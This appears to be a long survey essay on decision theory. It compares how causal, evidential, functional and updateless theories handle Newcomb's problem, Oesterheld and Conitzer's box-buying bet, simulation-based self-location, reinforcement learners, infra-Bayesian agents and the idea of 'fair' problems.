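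Soares and Levinstein, who defend FDT, write that there is not yet a full theory of counterlogicals, or of what makes two algorithms similar enough for their outputs to vary together. Yudkowsky and Soares call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. In UDT, Dai's "mathematical intuition" is a placeholder for the same missing theory. In the worked examples, the theorist supplies a graph of what depends on the algorithm's output, then applies the formula to it.

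MacDermott and colleagues describe this as an epistemic problem. You could in principle find out what CDT needs to know by randomly assigning acts to people facing the same problem, in a way no predictor could foresee, and recording how they did. But nobody has described an experiment that would show what a predictor would have forecast if the same function had returned a different output. Studying agents who run different functions isn't enough, for the same reason that FDT′ failed.

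Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical, and that people already cope with it. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from an unproved conjecture. This defence is weaker than it looks, because those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, while an FDT agent may be nearly certain of what it will output and still has to consider the alternative. Their better example is the claim that elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false, which seems to make sense even though we know the theorem is true.

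They also argue that CDT is no better off in a deterministic world. The past and the laws of nature allow only one act there, so a CDT agent that considers another is imagining something that could not have happened. This is a fair answer to the charge that FDT agents are deluded about what they control. But a break in the laws of nature is at least logically possible, and causalists have a well-developed method for working out what would happen after one.

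The gap can affect FDT's verdicts, as two of Soares and Levinstein's own cases show. In the first, you can shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them willing to shoot but certain to miss. Missing is worth −30, hitting 10 and holding fire 0. The lesion can't change what the FDT algorithm returns on a fixed input, so Soares and Levinstein have to decide how else it influences the act. They suppose that some people shoot or hold fire automatically and that FDT controls only the rest. For the rest, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so shooting is the right choice under FDT, even though most people in the ordinary population who shoot have the lesion. They say that filling in the details differently could give other answers.

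In the second case, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and you are confident that only a psychopath would press it. Soares and Levinstein suppose that being a psychopath depends partly on what your algorithm would output, so FDT recommends not pressing. They mention in a footnote that one could model the case like the shooting. FDT would then ignore the correlation between pressing and being a psychopath, and could recommend pressing if psychopaths are rare enough. Their choice of model is sensible, but they make it by considering what psychopathy is, and FDT itself doesn't determine which graph is right.

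Updateless EDT might avoid the difficulty, because it conditions on a policy and needs only ordinary evidence about how people with different policies fare. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only about problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion. But like EDT, it can't condition on anything with probability zero, so an agent that has worked out its own policy can't condition on any other.

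## Whether judging one act at a time can reach the same choices

FDT and UDT both need an account of what would follow if a function returned a different output, and that theory is unfinished. An agent would not need it if it could reach the same choices by judging each act as it comes up, using ordinary causal or evidential reasoning. CDT as it stands does not reach the same choices, and it can fail in a way that is harder to excuse than missing the million in Newcomb's problem.

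### A bet that CDT agents lose

A two-boxer who leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 is still richer than before. But *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a bet on which a CDT agent can expect to lose its own money, even though it is free not to play.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do, and she put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to take. Both of them think her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no coin or other random device whose result she can't foresee. The buyer's profit is then:

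| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An EDT agent reasons that whichever box it buys, its chance of finding money inside is only 25%. Buying is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so the agent declines, as an FDT agent does.

A CDT agent can't affect yesterday's prediction, so it uses the probabilities it had before considering its own choice. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be its probabilities that the seller predicted it would buy box 1, box 2 and neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of the boxes has a 50% chance or better of containing $3. Buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the agent buys it. As soon as it has paid, it agrees with the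 seller that the box is probably empty, and regrets the purchase. It could have foreseen this regret, but under CDT it still buys the box.

Lewis excused the two-boxers in Newcomb's problem on the grounds that they never had a chance at the million, but this buyer could have kept its dollar. A dominance argument doesn't support buying either, since each purchase loses money in one column of the table. As a causalist can point out, at least one box always has $3 in it, so anyone who declines passes up a $2 profit. But a predictable agent has no reliable way of collecting that profit.

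A longer version of the bet makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20, without having tried to predict whether the agent will accept. The CDT agent knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday it treats that purchase like any other future event, so it expects to lose $0.25 and pays the $0.20 to cancel. It would have lost nothing by refusing both offers. A set of bets or choices that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. An EDT agent that knew it would be following CDT by Tuesday would also pay to cancel, so the loss results from how the agent reasons on Tuesday.

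When a CDT agent paid for a one-boxing pill and then for an antidote, causalists could reply that the predictor had acted between the two purchases. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that in this case the predictor does not act between Monday and Tuesday.

### What causalists can say about the bet

The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, although a causalist might deny that anyone could predict a CDT agent even that well. The agent buys one of two boxes, so she would be right half the time by guessing. If her accuracy is ½ + ε, she makes a profit on average by putting in any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, she could put in $2.10. The CDT agent would then think at least one box is worth $1.05 or more, but the box it buys would be worth 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average. Most people are predictable to about this degree. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention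 an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it had lost. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

In the original bet, a buyer who let an unpredictable coin pick the box could expect to gain at least $0.50, whatever the seller predicted. But, as with the coin in Death in Damascus, a CDT agent sees no advantage in tossing it, and if the agent thinks the boxes are equally good, CDT lets it break the tie alphabetically. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. The agent then expects to lose a dollar by tossing the coin, so it chooses a box without it.

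Some causalists add to CDT the requirement that a choice be ratifiable. A choice is ratifiable if an agent that knew it would make that choice would still judge it best by CDT's standard. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but none of the three options in the bet is. An agent that knows it will buy box 1 would rather have box 2, and vice versa. An agent that knows it will buy neither thinks both are probably full, so it would rather buy one. If the agent can toss an unpredictable coin, a 50–50 choice between the boxes is ratifiable. But the seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, and then nothing is ratifiable again.

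On Tuesday, a CDT agent could also follow whatever plan it would have committed to on Monday. It would then keep its $0.20, because refusing both offers is plainly better than paying to avoid one. This rule doesn't help with Tuesday's bet taken alone, where the prediction comes before any plan. It also makes the agent's choices depend on trivial details. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent follows the plan it would have made before its first decision, it should one-box on Saturday, but only because the peppermint decision came before the scan.

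A better repair is to drop the assumption that the agent has only one set of probabilities. It could use two, one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by whichever set makes it look worse. Buying either box then looks bad, so the agent declines. In Newcomb's problem it still takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more whatever the probabilities are. This agent refuses to buy either box even though it is sure that one of them contains $3, which is odd, but less odd than paying $0.20 for nothing.

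Oesterheld and Conitzer call the bet "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", and it is certainly a bad result for that version. But their own suggestion about imprecise probabilities shows that an agent can avoid the loss and keep two-boxing, so the bet doesn't show that causalists are wrong about Newcomb's problem.

### Why EDT stops matching the best policy once the agent has looked

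Considering only the act is enough for EDT to decline the bet and to one-box in Newcomb's problem. EDT fails in transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker, where the agent observes something that depends on the prediction.

In these cases, we can write the value of a policy f, as judged before the agent observes anything, as

V(f) = Σ P(x | f) × EU(f(x) | x)

Here x runs over the observations the agent might make. P(x | f) is the probability that an agent with policy f observes x, and EU(f(x) | x) is what its act is worth once it has done so. An EDT agent that has observed x compares acts only by their EU. In Newcomb's original problem this does no harm, because every agent sees the same thing and P(x | f) is 1 for every policy. In transparent Newcomb, the part that EDT leaves out is most of what matters:

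| On seeing the large box full | Chance of seeing it full | Payoff once it has | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | 99% | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | 1% | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

Taking the small box whenever the large one is empty adds $10 to the top row and $990 to the bottom row, giving the earlier totals of $990,010 and $11,000. The EDT agent looks at the third column and takes both boxes. Similarly, paying the driver costs the hitchhiker $1,000 in the city, but being someone who pays raises the chance of getting there from 1% to 99%.

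The EDT agent hasn't miscalculated, but before looking in the box it would have paid money to commit itself to leaving the $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore think it would be hypocritical for evidentialists to complain that CDT agents change their minds in Newcomb's problem. EDT agents change their minds too, though they do so when their acts stop being evidence about what is in the box, rather than when they lose causal influence over it.

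### Might the agent be the simulation?

These calculations assume the agent is standing in front of the real boxes. Suppose the predictor makes its prediction by simulating the agent in detail. The simulated agent also seems to see two boxes and takes itself to be real, so an agent facing the boxes can't be sure whether it is the real agent or the simulation. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the large box. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested something like this in 2005, and several others have since.

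Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. With that probability, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 for the real agent, and otherwise it loses $1,000. A CDT agent should one-box if

s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

which is true if s is greater than 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If the agent thinks the two possibilities equally likely, one-boxing comes out ahead by $499,500.

The argument works only if the simulated agent cares about the real one's money. The simulation won't spend it, and may not exist for long after making its choice. If the agent values a dollar for its real counterpart at a fraction w of a dollar for itself, the condition becomes s × w × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000. If w is 1%, s must be more than 1 in 11. If w is zero, no credence is high enough, and an entirely selfish CDT agent takes both boxes. So the simulation argument works well for an agent with a goal in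 the outside world, such as getting money to a charity, and badly for one that only wants the money for its own enjoyment.

The reasoning extends to transparent Newcomb, because a simulated agent can see a simulated million. In FDT's reasoning, a single output determines both the prediction and the act, whereas here the agent affects the prediction if it is simulated and the act if it is real.

Many predictors don't run anything that could plausibly have experiences. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway, if behaving as the agent does is enough to make something a copy of it. This is much harder to believe, because an agent whose predictor worked from a questionnaire would then have to consider that it might be the questionnaire.

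### How far the simulation argument generalises

The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility, judged before the prediction and any observation. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent can always have reasonable beliefs about who and where it is that would make it content with that policy. They evaluate policies as EDT does, by conditioning on them. This choice of method matters when, for example, a predictor bases its prediction on the agent's DNA, since a CDT agent would see no point in committing to one-box at any time after its birth.

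When the predictor is imperfect, it is less clear how confident the agent should be that it is the simulation. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the large box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. This predictor is right 75% of the time. There is one agent if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where an experimenter wakes someone once or twice depending on a coin toss and she can't remember any earlier waking. "Halfers" say that she learns nothing about the coin by waking up, so the probability of heads is still 1/2. This implies that the agent's credence in being the simulation should be 1/4. "Thirders" give each of the three possible wakings equal credence, which makes it 1/3. Either credence is more than high enough to favor one-boxing.

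In harder problems the choice matters, and Cooper and colleagues use the thirders' rule:

P(s | π) = E[#(s) | π] / Σ E[#(s′) | π]

Here π is the agent's policy, which may involve randomising, s is a situation the agent might be in, and E[#(s) | π] is the expected number of times that situation occurs. The sum runs over all situations. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that when everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent, this rule makes every ex ante optimal policy ratifiable for CDT. A policy is ratifiable if, given that the agent follows it, no act does better than the ones it uses.

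#### Dorothea and Theodora

Other people are rarely exact copies, and the main example in the 2024 paper shows what to do about it. Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora has to decide twice, with a drug wiping her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

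F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is exactly how Theodora would behave if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then copied what most of them did with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations of her and one original. By the thirders' rule, she has a 1/7 chance of being the original.

Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. Her expected payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². With her new beliefs, CDT accepts three policies:

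| Dorothea cooperates | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Never | 2.08 |
| 36% of the time | 1.68 |
| 88% of the time | 2.19 |

The last is the best possible policy, and the middle one is the worst. CDT accepts the middle one because the agent considers changing its act on one occasion while everything else stays the same, and at 36% neither act does better than the other.

In general, the theorems establish that the policies CDT accepts are exactly those that satisfy

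∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every act a

A policy passes this test if no tiny shift of probability towards any act would raise expected utility to first order. The best policy always passes, but so does any other local maximum and sometimes a local minimum. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect simulator, the expected payoff is $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p), where p is the probability of one-boxing. This rises until p = 1, so CDT with these beliefs accepts only one-boxing. Dorothea, however, needs a further reason to choose an 88% chance of cooperating over never cooperating, and comparing the payoffs of whole policies would supply one.

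#### The conditions on the theorems

How much Cooper and colleagues can prove depends on how other things respond to the agent's policy:

- An exact simulation model exists if the response is a polynomial with no negative coefficients, when written in terms of the probabilities of the agent's acts. F is of this kind.
- If the response is merely continuous, simulation models can come as close to it as we like, and some sequence of policies that CDT accepts in those models approaches the best policy.
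- If the response is differentiable, the agent can use a model that is accurate only for small changes to its present policy. It must then think of the number of simulations as depending on its policy, though not causally.

Generalised Generalised Thirding is a version without simulations. It multiplies the expected number of times each situation occurs by a weight for how strongly whoever acts there responds to the agent's policy, and it also needs that response to be differentiable. Suppose a drug makes Dorothea choose at random a fifth of the time, and the probability that Theodora cooperates on both occasions equals the probability that the drugged Dorothea cooperates. No finite number of simulations can reproduce Theodora's behaviour, because its formula contains a square root. The best policy is to try to cooperate every time. With one suitable choice of weights, Dorothea has a credence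 of 1/6 in being herself and 5/6 in being Theodora. If she is herself, she loses 2 by cooperating. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance that both of Theodora's choices are cooperative by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. Her expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates.

This gets the right answer from a peculiar belief. Infinitely many sets of weights make CDT accept the same policies while giving Dorothea different credences about who she is. To find any of them, she must already know how Theodora responds to her policy, which is enough to work out the best policy directly. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, not only for the policies themselves. That is interesting if you already think CDT is right and want to know what you would have to believe for it to recommend one-boxing, but it gives other people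 little reason to adopt those beliefs.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if the response jumps suddenly at some policy, no reasonable theory of self-location always makes the best policy acceptable to CDT. They count a theory as reasonable if it requires an agent to take seriously the possibility of being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and to give no credence to situations that have no chance of arising.

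The theorems also assume that the agent and its copies can randomise independently. Without this assumption, judging one act at a time can again miss the best policy in the two-box bet. Suppose the seller simulates the buyer and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if the simulation takes neither. If the buyer and the simulation can't make different random choices, the best policy is to buy nothing. But a real buyer who expects the simulation to buy nothing thinks each box has an even chance of containing $3, and so wants one. If the agent is the simulation, its choice makes no difference, because the real buyer won't be buying. So if the agent has any credence in being the real buyer, it buys.

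### What learning agents settle on

A learning agent doesn't need a view about causation or simulations. It can try actions and repeat those that earn reward. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues examine what happens when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as on its act. In their example, if a company made its self-driving cars drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, the results would favour careful driving. But once other drivers know that the cars are always careful, they cut in front of them, which the random trial would not have revealed.

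Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, a common kind of reinforcement-learning agent that estimates the reward each act brings, mostly chooses the act with the highest estimate, and revises its estimates as rewards come in. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the small box is worth 5 and the large one 10 or nothing, and the predictor fills the large box with the same probability p with which the agent one-boxes. One-boxing then brings 10p on average and two-boxing 10p + 5, so the agent finds that two-boxing brings 5 more, whatever its current policy. If it keeps exploring and settles on a policy, it will be to two-box, and it will get 5 each time, whereas an agent that always one-boxed would get 10.

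This follows from a general theorem. If a learner comes to choose only the acts it rates highest, and its estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on, then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. So these learners end up choosing as a CDT agent would if it never considered that it might be a simulation. A learner that stops exploring can get stuck on one-boxing and do better than the others, but only because it never finds out that two-boxing would pay more.

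A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards vary continuously with the policy, but it may not be a good one. Suppose the agent plays a game with another player that has the same policy, and each player gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b* and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *b* is then ratifiable. The learner may also never settle. When Death predicts the agent's probabilities of going to Damascus and Aleppo, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each half the time. Learners of one standard type always favour one act, apart from occasional exploration, so they can't settle on an even split. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-act problem in which a type of learner that can mix its acts evenly moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close.

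The result depends on the predictor forecasting the agent's probabilities. If the predictor instead forecasts each act with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem in which the agent can see that one-boxing earns more. This may explain why unmodified reinforcement learners in an earlier experiment arrived at the solution to Newcomb's problem with the highest expected utility, which in discussions of the problem usually means one-boxing (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*).

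The source of an agent's rewards can also affect its choices. Oesterheld (2019) considers agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer who calculates the expected utility of each act. The agent's behaviour then depends on both the decision theory it uses to choose acts and the one the overseer uses to score them.

### An agent that compares policies directly

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that rates whole policies instead of acts. An infra-Bayesian agent can have several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them. It calculates each candidate policy's expected reward under each hypothesis and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

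In their version of Newcomb's problem, the rewards are:

| | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 |

The agent one-boxes with probability p. A predictor of accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so a perfect predictor predicts it with probability p and a useless one with probability 1/2. The expected reward works out as

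p(20α − 11) + 11 − 10α

The expected reward increases with p, the probability of one-boxing, if the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55. One-boxing is therefore best when the predictor is more accurate than that, and two-boxing is best when it is less accurate. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5 on average. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy throughout and got the corresponding reward.

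The agent had nothing to learn, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the reward table and the predictor's accuracy. They compared its choice with a CDT agent's and noted that an EDT agent would one-box too. Any program that put several values of p into the formula and picked the best would have done equally well. The experiment confirms that comparing policies works when the agent knows how the predictor responds to them, but not that an agent could find this out for itself.

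Aryal and colleagues ran classical learners only on bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms, with no predictor. In one task, the arm that usually gave the higher reward could also lose the agent 1,000 points in "risky" worlds. When 99% of worlds were risky but a classical Bayesian agent initially believed that only 1% were, its median shortfall from the best possible policy was 609.6 points, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. With accurate initial beliefs, the classical agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one, and when 99% of worlds were safe it did better, with a shortfall of 0.4 against 39.6. These results show how caution can help or hurt, but caution is not what makes the infra-Bayesian agent one-box. It one-boxes because, in its calculation, the chance of a full box changes with p. The CDT agent with imprecise probabilities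 was cautious in much the same way, but it took both boxes because it held their contents fixed while comparing its acts.

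## What the prediction depends on, and when a comparison of algorithms is fair

The infra-Bayesian agent one-boxed because its designers had told it that the prediction would follow its policy. Other predictors could be just as accurate using the agent's genes, its accent or the name of its decision theory instead of its policy. The best algorithm to have depends on the predictor, so nobody can call an algorithm the best without saying which predictors count.

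### Four kinds of predictor

As usual, the small box holds $1,000 and the large box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. Suppose first that the predictor models the agent's choice, perhaps by simulating it, and is right 99% of the time. CDT agents two-box (if they are sure they aren't the simulation), and EDT and FDT agents one-box. An agent that has a one-boxing algorithm before the prediction gets $979,000 more on average than one that has a two-boxing algorithm.

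Now suppose that the predictor ignores the agent's choice and examines its algorithm instead. It identifies the algorithm correctly 99% of the time, and fills the large box only if it identifies the algorithm as EDT. All three agents take both boxes. The FDT agent takes both because its output can't affect the reward, as with the mind-reader's prize for following EDT. The EDT agent already knows that it follows EDT, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the box. EDT agents average $991,000 and the others $11,000. Before the examination, a CDT or FDT agent should therefore be willing to pay up to $980,000 to become an EDT agent.

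People sometimes face mild versions of this. For example, your mother might offer to pay for lunch if you become someone who is repelled by eating animals. Ordering a salad isn't enough, because she can tell when you are lying. If lunch costs $20 and you expect to get $5,000 worth of pleasure from meat over the rest of your life, you should buy your own lunch. All three theories agree on this, as they would about buying a pill. You might also care about which desires you have, apart from how they affect your actions. Many people would refuse to acquire a wish to kill, even if they were guaranteed never to act on it, and they can count having the wish as a disadvantage.

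A predictor can also use a trait that merely correlates with the choice. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and that the predictor uses nationality. CDT and FDT agents take both boxes. So does an EDT agent that knows its nationality, because its choice then gives it no further evidence about the box. Suppose instead that the predictor uses a gene the agent can't observe. Half the population has the gene, 90% of carriers one-box, and 10% of non-carriers do. EDT's expected value is then $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so the EDT agent one-boxes.

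No algorithm can give an agent the gene, so the best algorithm is one that two-boxes, which always earns an extra $1,000. An EDT agent might refuse a free pill that would make it two-box, because it would see taking the pill as evidence that it lacked the gene. Scots who understand the nationality predictor can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. English agents could fake a Scottish accent, but that would help only if the predictor used accent to judge nationality.

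Finally, the predictor's simulation might be so crude that the agent can always tell whether it is inside it. The best policy is then to one-box if simulated and two-box if real, which earns $1,001,000. All three theories recommend this policy to an agent that cares about the real money even when it is the simulation. The online essay *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) explains why FDT no longer one-boxes in both cases. Knowing whether it is simulated would influence the agent's decision procedure, and this breaks the subjunctive dependence between the real choice and the simulated one. A competent predictor would therefore give the simulation the same evidence as the real agent.

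| What the predictor uses | CDT | EDT | FDT | Best algorithm to have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model of the agent's choice | Two-box | One-box | One-box | Any that one-boxes |
| The algorithm's name (EDT gets the million) | Two-box | Two-box | Two-box | EDT |
| A gene the agent can't observe | Two-box | One-box | Two-box | Any that two-boxes |
| A simulation the agent can recognise | Two-box only if real | Two-box only if real | Two-box only if real | Any that two-boxes only if real |

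MacAskill argues that most realistic predictors resemble the one that relies on nationality. A predictor might know how you have acted in the past, or it might paint the small box green because green is your favourite colour and you will struggle to leave that box behind. Neither method involves running your algorithm, and the predictor only has to do better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. On this view, FDT recommends two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to adopt FDT. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill answered that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

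That may be true for people who one-box for EDT's reasons. But Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the fact that a CDT agent would commit to one-boxing in advance, and that argument applies only when a commitment would change the forecast. A commitment can't change a forecast based on whether the agent is English or Scottish. Forecasts based on past behaviour are a harder case, because the same algorithm, or one very like it, produced the agent's earlier choices.

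It is also unclear which kind of predictor the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 online essay in defence of FDT, says that FDT doesn't recommend paying a human driver, because human drivers go by facial expressions, which are correlated with the decision but which the hitchhiker can't control. Another commenter replies that a human is probably a pretty good predictor of another human who is trying to follow FDT. The essay points out that people constantly reveal information about the rules they follow, sometimes by writing about them. The driver probably uses a mixture of modelling and mere correlation. With a life at stake and only $1,000 to pay, a little modelling is enough for FDT to recommend paying.

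### How much the predictor knows

The amount of information a predictor has affects what EDT recommends, but how the predictor gets it doesn't. Hoang (2020) formalizes this in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb’s paradox* by dividing an agent into a system that forms beliefs and a system that decides. The belief-forming system knows a lot about the deciding system but can't be certain what it will do, and assigns probability p to one-boxing. The predictor starts from the same prior, has all the agent's data and perhaps more, and arrives at its own probability ω that the agent will one-box. It then fills the large box with probability ω. The agent doesn't know ω, and its probability distribution over ω has variance σ².

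Since the agent trusts the better-informed predictor, learning its own choice would tell it something about ω, and so about the box:

- P(full | one-box) = p + σ²/p
- P(full | two-box) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The difference between these is σ²/(p(1 − p)). If the small box holds r and the large one may hold R, one-boxing has at least as high a conditional expected payoff if and only if

r/R ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p))

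The quantity p(1 − p) measures the agent's uncertainty about its own choice, so the right-hand side is the share of that uncertainty that the agent expects the predictor to have removed. Suppose the agent thinks itself equally likely to take one box or two, and r/R is 0.001, as it is with the usual sums. If the agent expects the predictor's probability to be either 90% or 10%, the share is 0.64, which is above 0.001, and it should one-box. If it expects either 51% or 49%, the share is 0.0004, which is below 0.001, and it should two-box. The share is close to one when the predictor is almost omniscient, and zero when the predictor knows no more than the agent does, in which case two-boxing is better however large the prize.

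This is Lewis's condition for EDT, with an explanation of where the correlation comes from. Hoang gives some plausible examples of how someone else might know your decision system better than you do. A philosopher who has put Newcomb's problem to generations of students may be very good at guessing what the next student will say. Social media companies have algorithms that predict what people will click on, and many users give little thought to how they decide.

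The theorem assumes that the predictor has all the agent's data. Hoang leaves open the more realistic case in which the agent and the predictor each know things that the other doesn't. An agent that has all the predictor's data can work out ω, and if the predictor then fills the box by an independent coin toss, the agent should two-box. The theorem also gives the same result for a gene test and a simulation that remove the same share of the uncertainty. So it explains when EDT recommends one-boxing, but it doesn't help us choose between EDT and FDT, which make different recommendations when the prediction is based on a gene test.

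### Fair problems

For any algorithm, someone could set up a problem that punishes whoever runs it, so no algorithm does best on every problem. Hoang proves a related result about choosing well by one's own standard. An agent chooses one of n closed boxes, and a predictor knows how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each one. The predictor puts a prize in the lowest-numbered box that the agent gives a probability of 1/n or less, which must exist because the probabilities add up to 1. The agent can work out which box has the prize, but by its own estimate it has at least a 1 − 1/n chance of choosing a different one, or at least 90% with ten boxes.

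Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can win every problem. They claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. A problem is unfair if its predictor rewards agents for using EDT, or pays a million to anyone who would two-box in some other problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because its predictor punishes people for two-boxing, regardless of how they reached that decision. Yudkowsky and Soares had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

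The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who published a long attack on FDT in June 2026, replies that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, since the money you get depends on your judgement in a decision problem. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* agrees, arguing that the predictor punishes people for picking the most useful option and that, because "useful" is a causal term, the problem targets agents who maximise causal expected utility.

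We can check whether a problem is fair by holding the behaviour fixed and changing the algorithm. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent bound by contract to one-box gets the same money as an FDT agent, and so does a follower of alphabetical decision theory who one-boxes. Newcomb's problem is therefore fair by the definition. If the predictor instead read the algorithm's name, changing the algorithm would change the payoff even if the behaviour stayed the same. Causalists can accept that Newcomb's problem is fair and still say that a fair problem may reward an irrational act.

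The definition has a more serious difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Soares raise in a footnote. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who does what the copy does. The payoff depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent always loses and agents with other algorithms may win. This seems unfair, so Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result in a matching game, where the copy is of the CDT agent. But they don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

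*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* uses the idea of matching games to explain why unfair problems shouldn't count. It looks at a problem called Newcomb's Revenge, in which the agent may take $1,000 and also gets $1,000,000 if it would two-box in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Its mirror image, Newcomb's Apology, pays the million to those who would one-box. There are also two predictors that simply pay a million to followers of one theory. The scores are:

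| | FDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| A million for CDT agents | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| A million for FDT agents | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If we give each problem and its mirror image the same weight, the last four rows cancel out and FDT wins on the first. The argument's weak point is the equal weights, which are reasonable for someone who knows nothing about who is watching, but people usually know something. In a world where only FDT's followers face persecution, the mirror-image world in which CDT's followers face it does not offset their losses.

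The FDT agent's poor score in Newcomb's Revenge also depends on deception. The predictor has to simulate an FDT agent that believes it is facing the ordinary problem. An FDT agent that knew it might be inside a Revenge simulation could two-box in the simulation too, and the real agent would then leave with $1,001,000. A comment by the essay's author gives an example with different stakes. The ordinary problem involves $1 and $1,000, while the Revenge problem, which depends on the agent's choice in the ordinary one, involves $1 million and $1 billion. If both might be going on and the agent can't tell them apart, FDT recommends two-boxing in the small problem. FDT's answer even to an ordinary Newcomb problem therefore depends on what other problems the agent might be in and how likely they are.

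### MacAskill's objections and success-first theories

This partly supports MacAskill's claim that the best algorithm depends on what the world is like. He also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares can't define the class of fair problems or explain why it is interesting. He adds that saying FDT does best in the standard cases begs the question, because each theory does best by its own definition of expected utility. CDT's defenders think two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, and EDT's defenders think not smoking has the higher expected utility in the smoking lesion. (MacAskill writes that EDT's adherents favour smoking there, evidently a slip.)

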